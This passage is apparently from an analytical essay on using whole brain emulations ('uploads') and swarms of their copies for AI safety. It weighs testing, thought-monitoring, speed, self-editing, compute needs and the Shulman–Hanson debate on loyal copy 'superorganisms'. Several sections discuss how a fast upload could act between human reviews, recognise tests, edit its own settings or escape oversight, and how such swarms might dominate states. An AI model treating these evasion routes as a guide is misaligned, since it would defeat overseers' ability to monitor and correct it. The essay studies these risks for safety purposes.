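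No agreed set of tests exists, and nobody knows what scores would be good enough. Linssen and Koene conclude that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. They also expect that losing a biological body could change a person's personality, needs and goals. If an upload seemed different from its original, testers might be unable to tell a copying error from an understandable reaction to being uploaded. Linssen and Koene suggest running the first tests immediately after the upload starts, before it has time to react. Early tests should help detect errors in the scan, but errors in the upload's learning rules would take months or years to show.

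Saved states are a big advantage in testing whether an upload is safe to run. Salamon points out that people could boot an upload from the same starting point again and again, and test it each time. Unlike a job candidate, the upload could go through a thousand emergencies and start each one with no memory of the others.

The results would still leave a lot of room for failure. Suppose an upload fails each trial with probability p, and it passes n independent trials in a row. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

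(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 perfect trials, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. A guardian that made one serious decision a day would make 3,650 in ten years, and with that failure rate about 11 would be bad. Testers could run more trials, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real job. An upload that knew about the trials would also have good reason to suspect that any emergency was a test, perhaps including the first real one.

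Knowing how people fail would help testers choose their tests. Eth expects psychology and psychiatry to make an upload much easier to screen than an AI built from scratch. He is probably right about familiar problems, such as depression or a lack of empathy, but a simulation can also fail in ways that no patient does. For example, if the computer updates the neurons in time steps that are too long, they can start firing in artificial synchrony. djbinder adds that wrong learning rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter. Psychiatry would therefore be less useful for screening a bad copy, which is when testers would need it most.

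### Whether an upload could hide its thoughts

Turchin also claims that an upload couldn't hide its thoughts, because they would take the form of inner speech. He proposes surrounding the upload with narrow AI programs that would record its thoughts, check for signs of mental illness, reward useful behaviour and keep its emotions within bounds.

Some thoughts do take the form of inner speech. *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) describes a study of four people with severe paralysis in which electrodes were used to decode sentences that participants imagined saying, with at most 74% accuracy. Software with access to every neuron in an upload could presumably do better.

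But people think in words much less than Turchin supposes. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The Phenomena of Inner Experience*, gave 30 students beepers that went off at random, and interviewed them about what was in their minds just before each beep. The students reported inner speech in about 26% of these moments, mental images in 34%, and a definite thought without words or images in 22%. Some students never reported inner speech, while others reported it in up to about three-quarters of their moments. The samples were small and included only students, and people may describe their own experience badly, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking is mostly inner dialogue.

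The words may not give the real reasons either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings that were actually identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. An upload could sincerely tell itself that it was closing a laboratory for safety when it was mainly angry with the director.

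A monitor would therefore have to read intentions from the activity of neurons, but Linssen and Koene note that researchers can't yet decode the meaning of spikes in general. djbinder thinks people can already see much more of what goes on inside language models, and doubts that an upload would be easier to trust. Recording everything would still be worthwhile, since investigators could go back to the recordings after something went wrong.

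Turchin wants to prevent fits of anger in the upload without removing its emotions, because an upload without emotions would no longer be human. But adjusting its emotions would also change the character that the testers had approved, and whoever adjusted them would have to know how much anger a good guardian should have.

### Living without a body or company

An upload would wake in a simulated body, in a robot or with no body. Turchin acknowledges that having no body and no friends could affect its state of mind, and that it might feel like a prisoner or a slave.

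The closest human comparison for losing a body is probably locked-in syndrome, in which people are conscious but almost completely paralysed. *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients* (Bruno et al., 2011) found that 47 of the 65 patients who rated their own well-being were happy and 18 were unhappy. Many of the people approached did not respond, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to. Still, the result suggests that people can adapt to losing nearly all movement. But these patients could still feel their bodies, and many had families around them, whereas an upload might depend on its builders for every sensation.

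There is more evidence about isolation. *Psychological Effects of Polar Expeditions* (Palinkas and Suedfeld, 2008) describes poor sleep, irritability, low mood and trouble concentrating among people wintering at polar stations. About 5% develop a psychiatric disorder, although others say they gained from the experience. Winters in Antarctica may also affect the brain. *Brain Changes in Response to Long Antarctic Expeditions* (Stahn and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of nine people before and after 14 months at a German station. Part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had shrunk by about 7% on average.

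In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days confined in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Basner and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* that one man had symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, while two had no notable problems. The crew reported many more conflicts with mission control than with one another, which is a reason to worry about supervising an isolated upload from outside.

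Solitary confinement looks worse. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba et al., 2014) found that inmates punished with solitary in New York City's jails were about seven times as likely to harm themselves as other inmates, after adjusting for serious mental illness and other factors. Some may have harmed themselves to get out of solitary. But O'Keefe and colleagues (2010) followed prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that most of those in segregation did not get worse, though critics have disputed the study's methods.

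It's hard to say how much of this applies to uploads. Polar and space crews are carefully selected, as an upload's original would be, but they have companions and know when they are going home. Prisoners are not selected for resilience and live in bleak cells, whereas an upload could have a pleasant virtual house and regular visitors. Some causes of distress in Antarctica, such as months of darkness, would be easy to leave out of a simulation. But an upload made by a destructive scan would know that its original body was dead and that it could never go back.

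The best response is to give the upload company and comfortable surroundings, which requires no new brain science. But the visitors would have to experience time at the same rate as the upload.

### Running a thousand times faster

Hanson's estimate, which Eth cites, is that uploads might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people. A year has about 8,766 hours, so at that speed a subjective year would pass in

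8,766 / 1,000 ≈ 8.8 hours

An upload running about 1,000 times faster than a human would live for almost a year if left on overnight. A question that took ten seconds to ask would last 2.8 hours for the upload, so ordinary conversation would be impossible. The upload would experience the equivalent of Mars-500, a 520-day isolation experiment, in about half a day. In 45 days it would live for about 123 years, longer than any human on record, and nobody knows what a human memory would be like after that.

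Correction would be equally slow. If a monitor raised an alarm and a human supervisor took ten minutes to decide what to do, the upload would have a week of its own time to act. If outsiders reviewed its conduct once a month, it would have more than 80 years between reviews. Software could stop it sooner, but only if the designers had already worked out which signs to look for.

Salamon presents high speed as an advantage. If a project led its rivals by four years and its uploads ran 1,000 times faster, they would have 4,000 years to design careful safety measures. But this assumes that they would stay sane and keep caring about the same things for that long. Apart from some prisoners who have spent decades in solitary confinement, the evidence from isolation covers a few years at most.

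This speed looks out of reach with present hardware. Simulators update the neurons every 100 microseconds of brain time, so running N times faster than real time means finishing each update in 100/N microseconds. djbinder estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that the arithmetic alone would take about 11 microseconds on 20,000 GPUs, which is too slow for even a tenfold speedup, where each update must finish in 10 microseconds. At 1,000 times normal speed, each update would have to finish in 0.1 microseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so signals couldn't cross a large data centre before the next update was due.

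At djbinder's limit of about five times normal speed, a subjective year would take 73 days. Talking to the upload would be slow but possible, and supervisors could follow what it was doing. The problem could become extreme later, with faster and more compact computers.

Outsiders could simply pause the upload or slow it down whenever they wanted to talk, and it wouldn't notice the wait. But if they did this often, it would lose most of its speed advantage. Turchin expects that advantage to be modest anyway. He estimates that running 1,000 times faster would improve performance by only about log(1,000) times, which is three in base 10 or about seven with the natural logarithm (he doesn't give the base). By his estimate, supervisors would be giving up normal contact with the upload for a fairly small gain.

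He counts speed among the increases in ability that people could measure and reverse. They could slow the upload down again, but that would not undo any changes caused by the extra years it had lived through. Restarting it from an earlier saved state would undo them, but the upload would also lose everything it had learned since then.

### How an upload might change itself

A person who runs on a computer can, in principle, edit their own brain. Turchin thinks this would lead to little improvement, because he estimates that an upload would take up about 10¹⁵ bytes but have no more working memory than a human, so it could never hold its own workings in mind. Eth also thinks the brain's messy design would probably prevent rapid self-improvement. Salamon says the brain looks like "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part disrupts others.

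Turchin's comparison is weaker than he suggests. No programmer can hold a whole operating system in mind either, but programmers still improve them all the time because people built these systems in separate parts and wrote down what each part does. Nobody has such a description of the brain, and if neuroscientists produced one, much of the protection would disappear.

An upload could also improve itself without understanding much about how it works. Salamon observes that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that people could do the same with uploads. An upload could save its state, make a change, test itself on a set of problems, and keep the change only if it did better. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* likewise assumes that a complete upload could raise its own intelligence. Trial and error would be slow for a single upload, because the effects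 of a change on judgement might take months to appear. A swarm is a bigger concern because many copies could try many changes at once.

Changes that don't increase intelligence are much easier. The fruit-fly model by Shiu and colleagues used one number to set the strength of every synapse, and a human emulation would probably have many settings that apply across the whole brain. Editing one would take seconds. An upload could make itself less tired, lonely or bored, as people already try to do with drugs, and it might badly want to after a subjective year alone.

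Salamon warns that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". djbinder notes that making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention than a minor chemical change. The results might also be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose design people controlled. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes a workshop where Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. He also asked what would happen if giving up some humanity brought an advantage.

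Eth accepts that every modification would carry some risk of changing an upload's values, but he expects uploads to avoid becoming people they wouldn't want to be. They would need to know what a change would do before they made it. Some patients who take a drug for Parkinson's disease become compulsive gamblers, and few expect this when they start. After a change, the upload would be judging it with the altered brain. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* reviews 19 people who developed paedophilia after brain disease, some of whom were recorded as lacking insight into their own condition.

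The strongest reply is that restarting the upload from a saved state works even if nobody understands what went wrong. But someone other than the upload has to notice the change and decide that it is damage rather than the ordinary effect of experience. Whether they would be entitled to restart the upload against its wishes is a separate question.

The builders could also deny the upload access to its own settings. For an upload that works as a researcher, this mostly requires ordinary computer security. It would be much harder with a guardian. Turchin wants his to be the operating system for most of the world's computers, and someone would have to keep it out of the computers it runs on.

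## How many copies of a person could outperform any person

One upload running at normal speed could do only what its original could do. A swarm would have to do far more to outperform any person, and writers on uploading have suggested several ways it might. Running uploads faster, or running more of them, would get more done, but no upload would think better than the person it came from. Two more speculative methods, selecting improved copies and joining several minds into one, might produce better thinking, which Bostrom called quality superintelligence.

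### Speed and numbers

Bostrom expected digital minds to be fast partly because their components would be about ten million times faster than neurons, as *Superintelligence 5* notes. Early uploads would be far slower than this suggests. Even at djbinder's limit of about five times human speed, they would think no more deeply than humans do.

Adding copies is simpler than speeding them up, but it helps only with work that people can divide. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much sooner N processors finish a job than one does, and it applies equally well to people. If a share s of the job has to happen in sequence, and the workers can divide the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

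S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before, a thousand copies would finish it only about 20 times as fast as one copy. Adding more copies could never raise the speed-up above 20 times. The table gives the speed-up for other cases.

| Share done in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
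| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 909 |

Extra speed helps much more than extra copies on a project like the one where 5% of the work must be done in sequence, as long as nobody has to wait for the outside world. A thousand copies running at five times normal speed would finish it 98 times as fast as one copy at normal speed, because the sequential steps would speed up too. Five thousand copies at normal speed would finish it only about 20 times as fast.

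Amdahl's law also leaves out the time that copies spend keeping one another informed. If each copy adds coordination work equal to a millionth of the whole project, the swarm is fastest with just under 1,000 copies. The speed-up is about 19 at that size, about 17 with 10,000 copies, and less than 7 with 100,000.

*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a sufficiently fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do. The possible exception it considers is that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one person would mostly lack this advantage. If n copies all estimate the same quantity, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging those of

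n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two advisers. Nobody knows what ρ would be for uploads, but copies made last week from the same saved state would share nearly all their blind spots. A swarm that had to make difficult decisions would therefore need several originals, however good the best candidate was.

### What Turchin's logarithm assumes

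Turchin expects much less from speed. He estimates that the gain grows with the logarithm of speed, so running 1,000 times faster would give a three- to sevenfold improvement. He cites earlier work with Denkenberger for this estimate but doesn't derive it in the draft.

The formula can't be right as it stands, because the logarithm of one is zero and an upload running at normal speed would therefore have zero performance. A more sensible reading is that every tenfold speed-up adds the same amount to performance. This could be roughly true of a single hard question, where the first hour of thought usually helps more than the hundredth. Someone who lacks the key idea after ten hours may still lack it after 10,000.

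Turchin's range of three to seven is clearly too low for separate jobs, because an upload running 1,000 times faster would finish 1,000 times as many of them. Most large projects would probably gain less than that, because some of the time is spent waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people. Amdahl's law covers this case too, if s is the share of time spent waiting. With 5% waiting, a 1,000-fold speed-up finishes the project about 20 times sooner. To get Turchin's range, waiting would have to take up between 14% and 33% of the time, which seems realistic for laboratory science but too high for mathematics.

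A logarithmic gain can also have a large effect. If each doubling of thinking time added 50 points to a chess player's rating, a 1,000-fold speed-up, or about ten doublings, would add 500 points. The faster player should then score about 95% against an otherwise equal opponent. So even if Turchin is right that the gain is logarithmic, a fast upload could win most contests against people of equal ability.

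### Fresh copies and shared training

People do their best thinking for only part of the day. Shulman proposed saving an upload's state regularly, finding the saved state that worked best, and starting a copy from it for each short task. When the copy finished, its operators would delete it and run another fresh copy on the same hardware. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

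A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an upload that never had to rest could plausibly work 4.2 times as many. If it also always worked at its peak, and its peak output were 1.5 times its average, it would do about 6.3 times as much work as the employee. Restarting it would probably take only minutes on a good network, because an upload that needed 1 to 3 petabytes of memory would have 50 to 150 gigabytes on each of 20,000 GPUs.

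Longer jobs are harder because a fresh copy knows nothing about what the last one did. Shulman suggests letting one copy learn what the job requires, saving its state again, and dividing the remaining work among copies made from that state. But the learning still has to happen in sequence. If each copy also had to spend 15 minutes reading its predecessor's notes, that would take up a quarter of an hour-long session.

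Shulman also points out that this gain might be a one-time, fixed multiplier on output. The swarm would then do more work on the same hardware, but its best thinking would be no better than that of one person at their best.

Training becomes more worthwhile as the swarm grows. If one upload spends ten years learning a profession and the swarm then makes 10,000 copies of it, the training averages less than nine hours per copy. The first upload would still need the ten years, or two years if it ran at five times human speed.

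A swarm could also assign copies of the same person to a hundred fields, more than any human has time to study. It would then have a hundred specialists but nobody who knew all the fields. Two specialists would still have to communicate in words to work out an idea that depended on both law and chemistry. Like using fresh copies, specialization would make the swarm stronger as a group without making any member more intelligent than a person could be.

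### Testing thousands of variants

Shulman expected larger gains from experiments on the copies. Researchers could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, use the best as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He thought most of these alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but that a few might make them more productive. Some improvements would work only in copies of the person in whom researchers had found them.

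A single round of selection produces limited gains. If the variants' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Testing a thousand times as many copies increases the gain by only about half. The mean may also be well below the original person's level if most of the changes are harmful.

The expected gain also depends on how well the test measures real ability. If scores have a correlation of r with ability, the gain is multiplied by r, so a test with r = 0.5 would reduce it from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.6. Researchers could probably measure puzzle-solving speed quite well, but judgement is much harder to measure. Testers would also have to measure the copies' values, because testing for intelligence alone would do nothing to preserve them.

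Repeating the process could do more than enlarging it, because each generation would start from the best of the previous one. This might eventually produce minds of higher quality than any human's. If researchers were careful and gave each generation six months of its own time to show its abilities, ten generations would take a year at five times human speed.

Turchin lists selection by genetic algorithms among six routes from uploads to superintelligence, most of which he expects not to produce explosive growth. He may be right about early uploads, which would be expensive to run in large numbers, but his view is less convincing once hardware is cheap and the first few generations have produced researchers better at the work than the people who started it.

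### Joining minds directly

Another route on Turchin's list is "uploads coalescence", which he credits to Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), they describe making artificial connections between two or more brains. A weak connection might only improve communication, but a strong one might merge the minds, like a split-brain operation in reverse. In that operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, one half can often respond to something the other half hasn't seen.

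Connecting uploads would require no surgery, since the fibres would be software. Recent copies of the same person should be the easiest to connect, because they would still represent most things with the same patterns of neural activity, but they would have little to tell each other. Copies that have learned different things would be more useful to connect, but this should also be harder because their patterns would have had more time to diverge.

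If two minds could be merged, the resulting mind might be able to consider the law and the chemistry at the same time. That would be better thinking, possibly of a kind no person can do. No experiment has come close to showing that two adult minds can merge and still function. Even a successful merger would produce a new mind whose character nobody had tested.

### How many uploads the world's chips could run

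All of these methods depend on having enough computers. On Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs for one human brain with the simplest simulated neurons, a swarm of 10,000 uploads would need

20,000 × 10,000 = 200 million GPUs

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 equaled about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which roughly 16 million were probably in operation. All the AI chips sold by then could therefore have run about 1,000 uploads in total.

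Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If the total from the end of 2025 grew at that rate, it would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026, enough for 2,600 uploads, and 200 million by about the middle of 2028. Epoch AI doesn't think such rapid growth can last long without dramatic changes to the economy, because annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion. But even if the total grew only 30% a year from the end of 2026, it would reach 200 million in about 2032, well before the date most forecasts give for the first human emulation.

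So the world will probably have enough chips for 10,000 uploads before it has any uploads. It is less clear how many of those chips a swarm could get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for 85 uploads at 20,000 GPUs each. To run 10,000 uploads on the same hardware, engineers would have to make them about 120 times more efficient, so that each needed 170 GPUs.

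Even that may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that the H100-equivalent measures peak 8-bit arithmetic, which isn't the main limit on brain simulations. If uploads ran 120 times slower than real time, as the Fudan simulation did at its slowest, 10,000 of them would do only as much thinking as 83 people. Running them all in real time on OpenAI's 2025 hardware would then take about a 14,000-fold efficiency gain.

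Shulman's short-lived copies might allow a further saving beyond those from spike-driven software. Copies made from the same saved state start with identical synapses, so a computer could in principle store one shared record of them, plus whatever changes in each copy. AI companies already serve many users from a single stored set of a model's weights. Schons's estimate is for one brain, so it doesn't include this saving. The saving would shrink as the copies learned different things, so a swarm of experienced individuals would need much more memory than a swarm of fresh duplicates.

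### What human teams have shown

Research on human teams gives mixed support to the idea that numbers alone produce better results. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Smaller teams tended to introduce new ideas and larger ones to develop existing ones. This doesn't prove that adding people makes a team less original, since large teams may form for a different kind of project.

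Larger groups of researchers also seem to run into harder problems. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In a field like this, a swarm that made the research workforce 18 times larger might only maintain the old rate of progress.

A reader of *Superintelligence 5* counted the entries in four lists of significant advances and made a stronger claim, that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The lists are weak evidence, because the people who compile them may pick a similar number of highlights from every period, however much science there was.

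Readers also disagreed about the cause. The one who had done the counting blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. An early experiment that won a Nobel Prize needed a sheet of graphene and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require two sheets separated by a layer of boron nitride, with wires in exact positions and every surface perfectly clean.

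If organisation is the main obstacle, a swarm could do much better than a university, because its members would share the same training and could copy whoever had understood a new result. If the problems have become harder, the swarm would face the same diminishing returns as everyone else. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Organisations can also be slow to react. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a chain of shops that may have spent months designing good procedures against theft. When someone steals chewing gum, the chain can still respond no faster than the employee on the spot. A swarm would have the same weakness in an emergency it hadn't planned for, but its member on the spot might think five times faster than the shop employee. That member could also be a copy of the swarm's best member, whereas a company can't put its best employee in every shop.

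### Ten thousand AI agents

The most impressive recent example of many copies working together used AI agents, not people. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years, by proving within 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can break down.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some looked for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and used the company's Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to put the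 proof into a form a computer could check.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so they seem to have done most of their work separately. Mathematics suits this approach because thousands of agents can try different ideas at once, only one has to succeed, and a computer can check the result. The run shows that copies of a single model can divide a very hard problem and use one another's discoveries, which is encouraging for the swarm proposal.

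It is much less clear how much the number of agents contributed. Nobody has reported giving the same problem to 100 agents, or to one. OpenAI also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the run, and its staff made some of the important decisions about where to direct effort. Credit is also disputed. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see related work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster before it was released, but can't rule out that data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models.

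Each upload would have the ability of one person, whereas each agent ran on a model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Much of a swarm's work also could not be checked by a program, as a proof can. If 10,000 uploads disagreed about whether a foreign laboratory was dangerous, for example, no program could determine which of them were right.

The agents cost far less than uploads would. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, at around $10 an hour or less. At djbinder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour for an upload, the same number of hours would cost about $35 billion. Uploads might need fewer hours or more, but they would have to be thousands of times more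 productive per hour to match the agents' cost.

A swarm of uploads would make little sense as a way to get more research done, because AI agents already do some of it far more cheaply. A better reason to create one is that people might trust uploads more than AI agents.

### A superintelligence or a very large organisation

Bostrom's standard for a collective superintelligence, as quoted in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, is that the group's performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Companies and scientific fields already outperform any one person, so doing that is not enough to meet the standard.

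Consider a swarm of 10,000 uploads that used every method short of altering or joining minds. With a gain of 6.3 from constant work at peak alertness, and a fivefold speed-up, it would do the work of

10,000 × 6.3 × 5 = 315,000 people

UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in the world in 2018, so this swarm would be equivalent to less than 4% of them. It might still achieve more than its share, because every member could be a copy of an outstanding scientist and they could coordinate unusually well. But just matching the world's researchers in hours of work would take about 280,000 uploads, which would need 5.6 billion GPUs at 20,000 each.

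A swarm of 10,000 would therefore be a very large, fast organisation that could beat any individual at almost any work its members could divide, but every idea would still have to occur to someone with a human-level mind. It might become a collective superintelligence if uploads became cheap enough to run by the million, though it would then also have to outperform the AI systems of the time. Selecting or merging uploads might achieve this with far fewer of them, by producing members cleverer than any person. However, those members would also be the least like the people they came from, and the case for trusting the swarm depends on that likeness.

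## Whether a swarm would stay united and stay human

A swarm's members would have to keep working toward the same goals while thousands of them led separate lives, and they would have to remain minds that people had reason to trust. Shulman and Hanson disagree about how loyal copies could be to one another, but both expect uncontrolled competition to change what uploads value.

### Why copies might stay loyal

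Copies made from one saved state start with the same motives, so their operators can learn about all of them by studying a few. Shulman suggests using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software to determine the copies' loyalties. Once the copies start work, they begin to diverge because their experiences differ. Before they diverge far, each copy lets the operators delete it and start a fresh one from the tested state. He concludes that any number of copies could keep the same motives this way and work together even where no law bound them.

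He expects these groups, which he calls superorganisms, to outcompete uploads who want to stay alive, because only a group that accepts deletion can make full use of fresh copies and large-scale experiments. Such a group could also profit more from its own discoveries. Suppose researchers find a way to train uploads to do twice as much work. If the improved copies multiply freely, they compete with one another until their wages fall, and most of the benefit goes to their customers. A loyal group could limit its numbers, keep its prices up and spend the profits on more experiments, without needing a court to stop its members from copying themselves.

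A government could forbid all this, but Shulman doubts that a national ban would last. He imagines an economy that doubles every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 90-fold in six months. A country that allowed superorganisms could soon be so much richer and better armed than its neighbours that they would have to drop their bans or accept its dominance.

He also imagines a war between a country of superorganisms and a country of uploads who each want to survive. Either side could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. The uploads who want to survive would each face a 90% chance of death, a strong reason not to attack. For the superorganisms, the loss would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because they could use what they had captured to build new hardware and run new copies. Growing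 back from a tenth of their former size would take about 3.3 doublings, or 13 weeks at the same rate.

The example probably exaggerates the difference. Hanson argued in 1994 that soldiers with backups are mostly cheaper labour, and we can infer little from that about whether attacking is easier than defending. *The Age of Em* adds that uploads who didn't fear death would still fear the destruction of war. An attack that killed 90% of the copies would also destroy data centres and perhaps the saved states. Still, a very loyal swarm might accept losses that no human army would, including the deaths of ordinary people who have no copies.

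### What a copy would have to believe

The scheme works only if the copies accept deletion and still accept it when the time comes. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is Relation R (psychological connectedness, continuity, or both) rather than personal identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means an overlapping chain of strong connections, so a woman of 80 can be continuous with the girl she was at eight even if she remembers almost nothing from that age. If it doesn't matter what causes these links, a copy on new hardware can have everything that matters in survival.

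Suppose operators save an upload's state on Monday night, start a copy on Tuesday morning and delete it that evening. On Wednesday they start another copy from the same state. The Wednesday copy is continuous with Monday's upload but remembers nothing of Tuesday, so it is more like the deleted copy's sibling than its future self. To accept deletion, the Tuesday copy has to think it enough that someone with almost the same memories and character carries on. Hanson thought some uploads would see deletion as little worse than getting too drunk to remember a party.

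The comparison is reasonable when only a day is lost. It is much less convincing for a copy that has spent ten years learning a profession or has made a close friend, so the scheme suits short jobs best.

Philosophers are divided on related questions. *Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009) reported a poll of 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter. Of those polled, 36.1% said the person survives, 31.1% said the person dies, and the rest gave other answers. Shulman took this as a sign that many people could accept a broad view of survival, though he conceded that the question wasn't about siblings.

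Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading someone is possible only if a mind is an abstract object rather than a particular concrete thing. A person could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies, and deleting one would presumably be like burning one copy of the novel. But he also says that uploading is incompatible with the leading theories of personal identity, insofar as they treat the mind as a concrete thing. If those theories are right, each deletion could be the death of a separate individual.

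Whether the swarm holds together depends on what the copies believe. A copy might agree to be deleted even if it thought deletion was death. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Such dedication may be a more reliable basis for a swarm than a theory of identity, because a dedicated person could keep the commitment even after changing their mind about the theory.

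A selfish upload also has some reason to want loyal copies. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will probably get the most of what it wants if B and C care equally about each other. Shulman therefore expects A to train its descendants to be more loyal. But people had trusted the original as they were, and this training would deliberately change what B and C want. The original's past life is also weaker evidence of how the copies will behave when they need more training to accept deletion.

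Operators could at least test the agreement by telling copies they were about to be deleted and seeing what they did. However, a copy on a real job might discover something no test had covered, for example that its employers were using its work for a purpose it hated.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* first challenges the idea that large groups can easily share values. Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that a large mind could store in all its parts using almost no resources. He doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. Parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may also develop different values, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources.

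He sees evidence for this in nature and society. Values are more unified within one animal's brain than across a family or species, and more unified within a team or firm than across a nation. He also points out that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. If the benefits of sharing more values outweighed the drawbacks, this would suggest only that groups should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one group should take over the world.

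His objections to the scheme for uploads are more practical. If a swarm always restarts from one central template, it loses much of what its copies learn. One copy might adapt to tax law and another to chip design, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned. The template that does best on average could be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task. Genetic and cultural evolution have also long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

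Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains from coordination. An upload could agree in advance that its copy would start with certain resources and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself, much as farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people. Extending these rights to copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

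In a later addition, he accepted that copies of one intensively trained upload would share values more easily and so coordinate a bit better, but he saw no reason to expect much more coordination at larger scales.

The ability to reset copies weakens his general argument. No family or company can restore its members to an earlier state, so the history of human organisations is a poor guide to how united a swarm could be. Resetting also restores the whole brain, so nobody has to separate a person's values from the rest of the mind.

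His point about adaptation is much harder to answer. A swarm can save a new template after a copy has learned something useful, but the new template will include everything else that changed. Suppose that each update shifts the template's values by a small amount d. If the shifts are in random directions, the typical distance from the original after n updates is about

d√n

After 100 updates of equal size, the template would be about 10 steps from the original if the updates were in random directions, and 100 steps away if they were all in the same direction. Testers who compared each template only with the previous one would see a single small step each time, and might approve them all. They would also have to compare each template with the original, and distinguish drift from ordinary learning.

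Contracts also need someone to enforce them, because a copy that runs out of money has a strong incentive to break its agreement. In a world of uploads, the police would probably be uploads too, and one country's courts have little power over another country. Shulman's scheme could help most in these cases, by producing copies that stay loyal without enforcement.

The two writers disagree less about the swarm proposal than they seem to. Hanson mainly argues against the idea that superorganisms would grow to include a whole civilisation. He accepts that copies have an advantage at smaller scales, and a swarm of 10,000 copies trained for one job might well be small enough.

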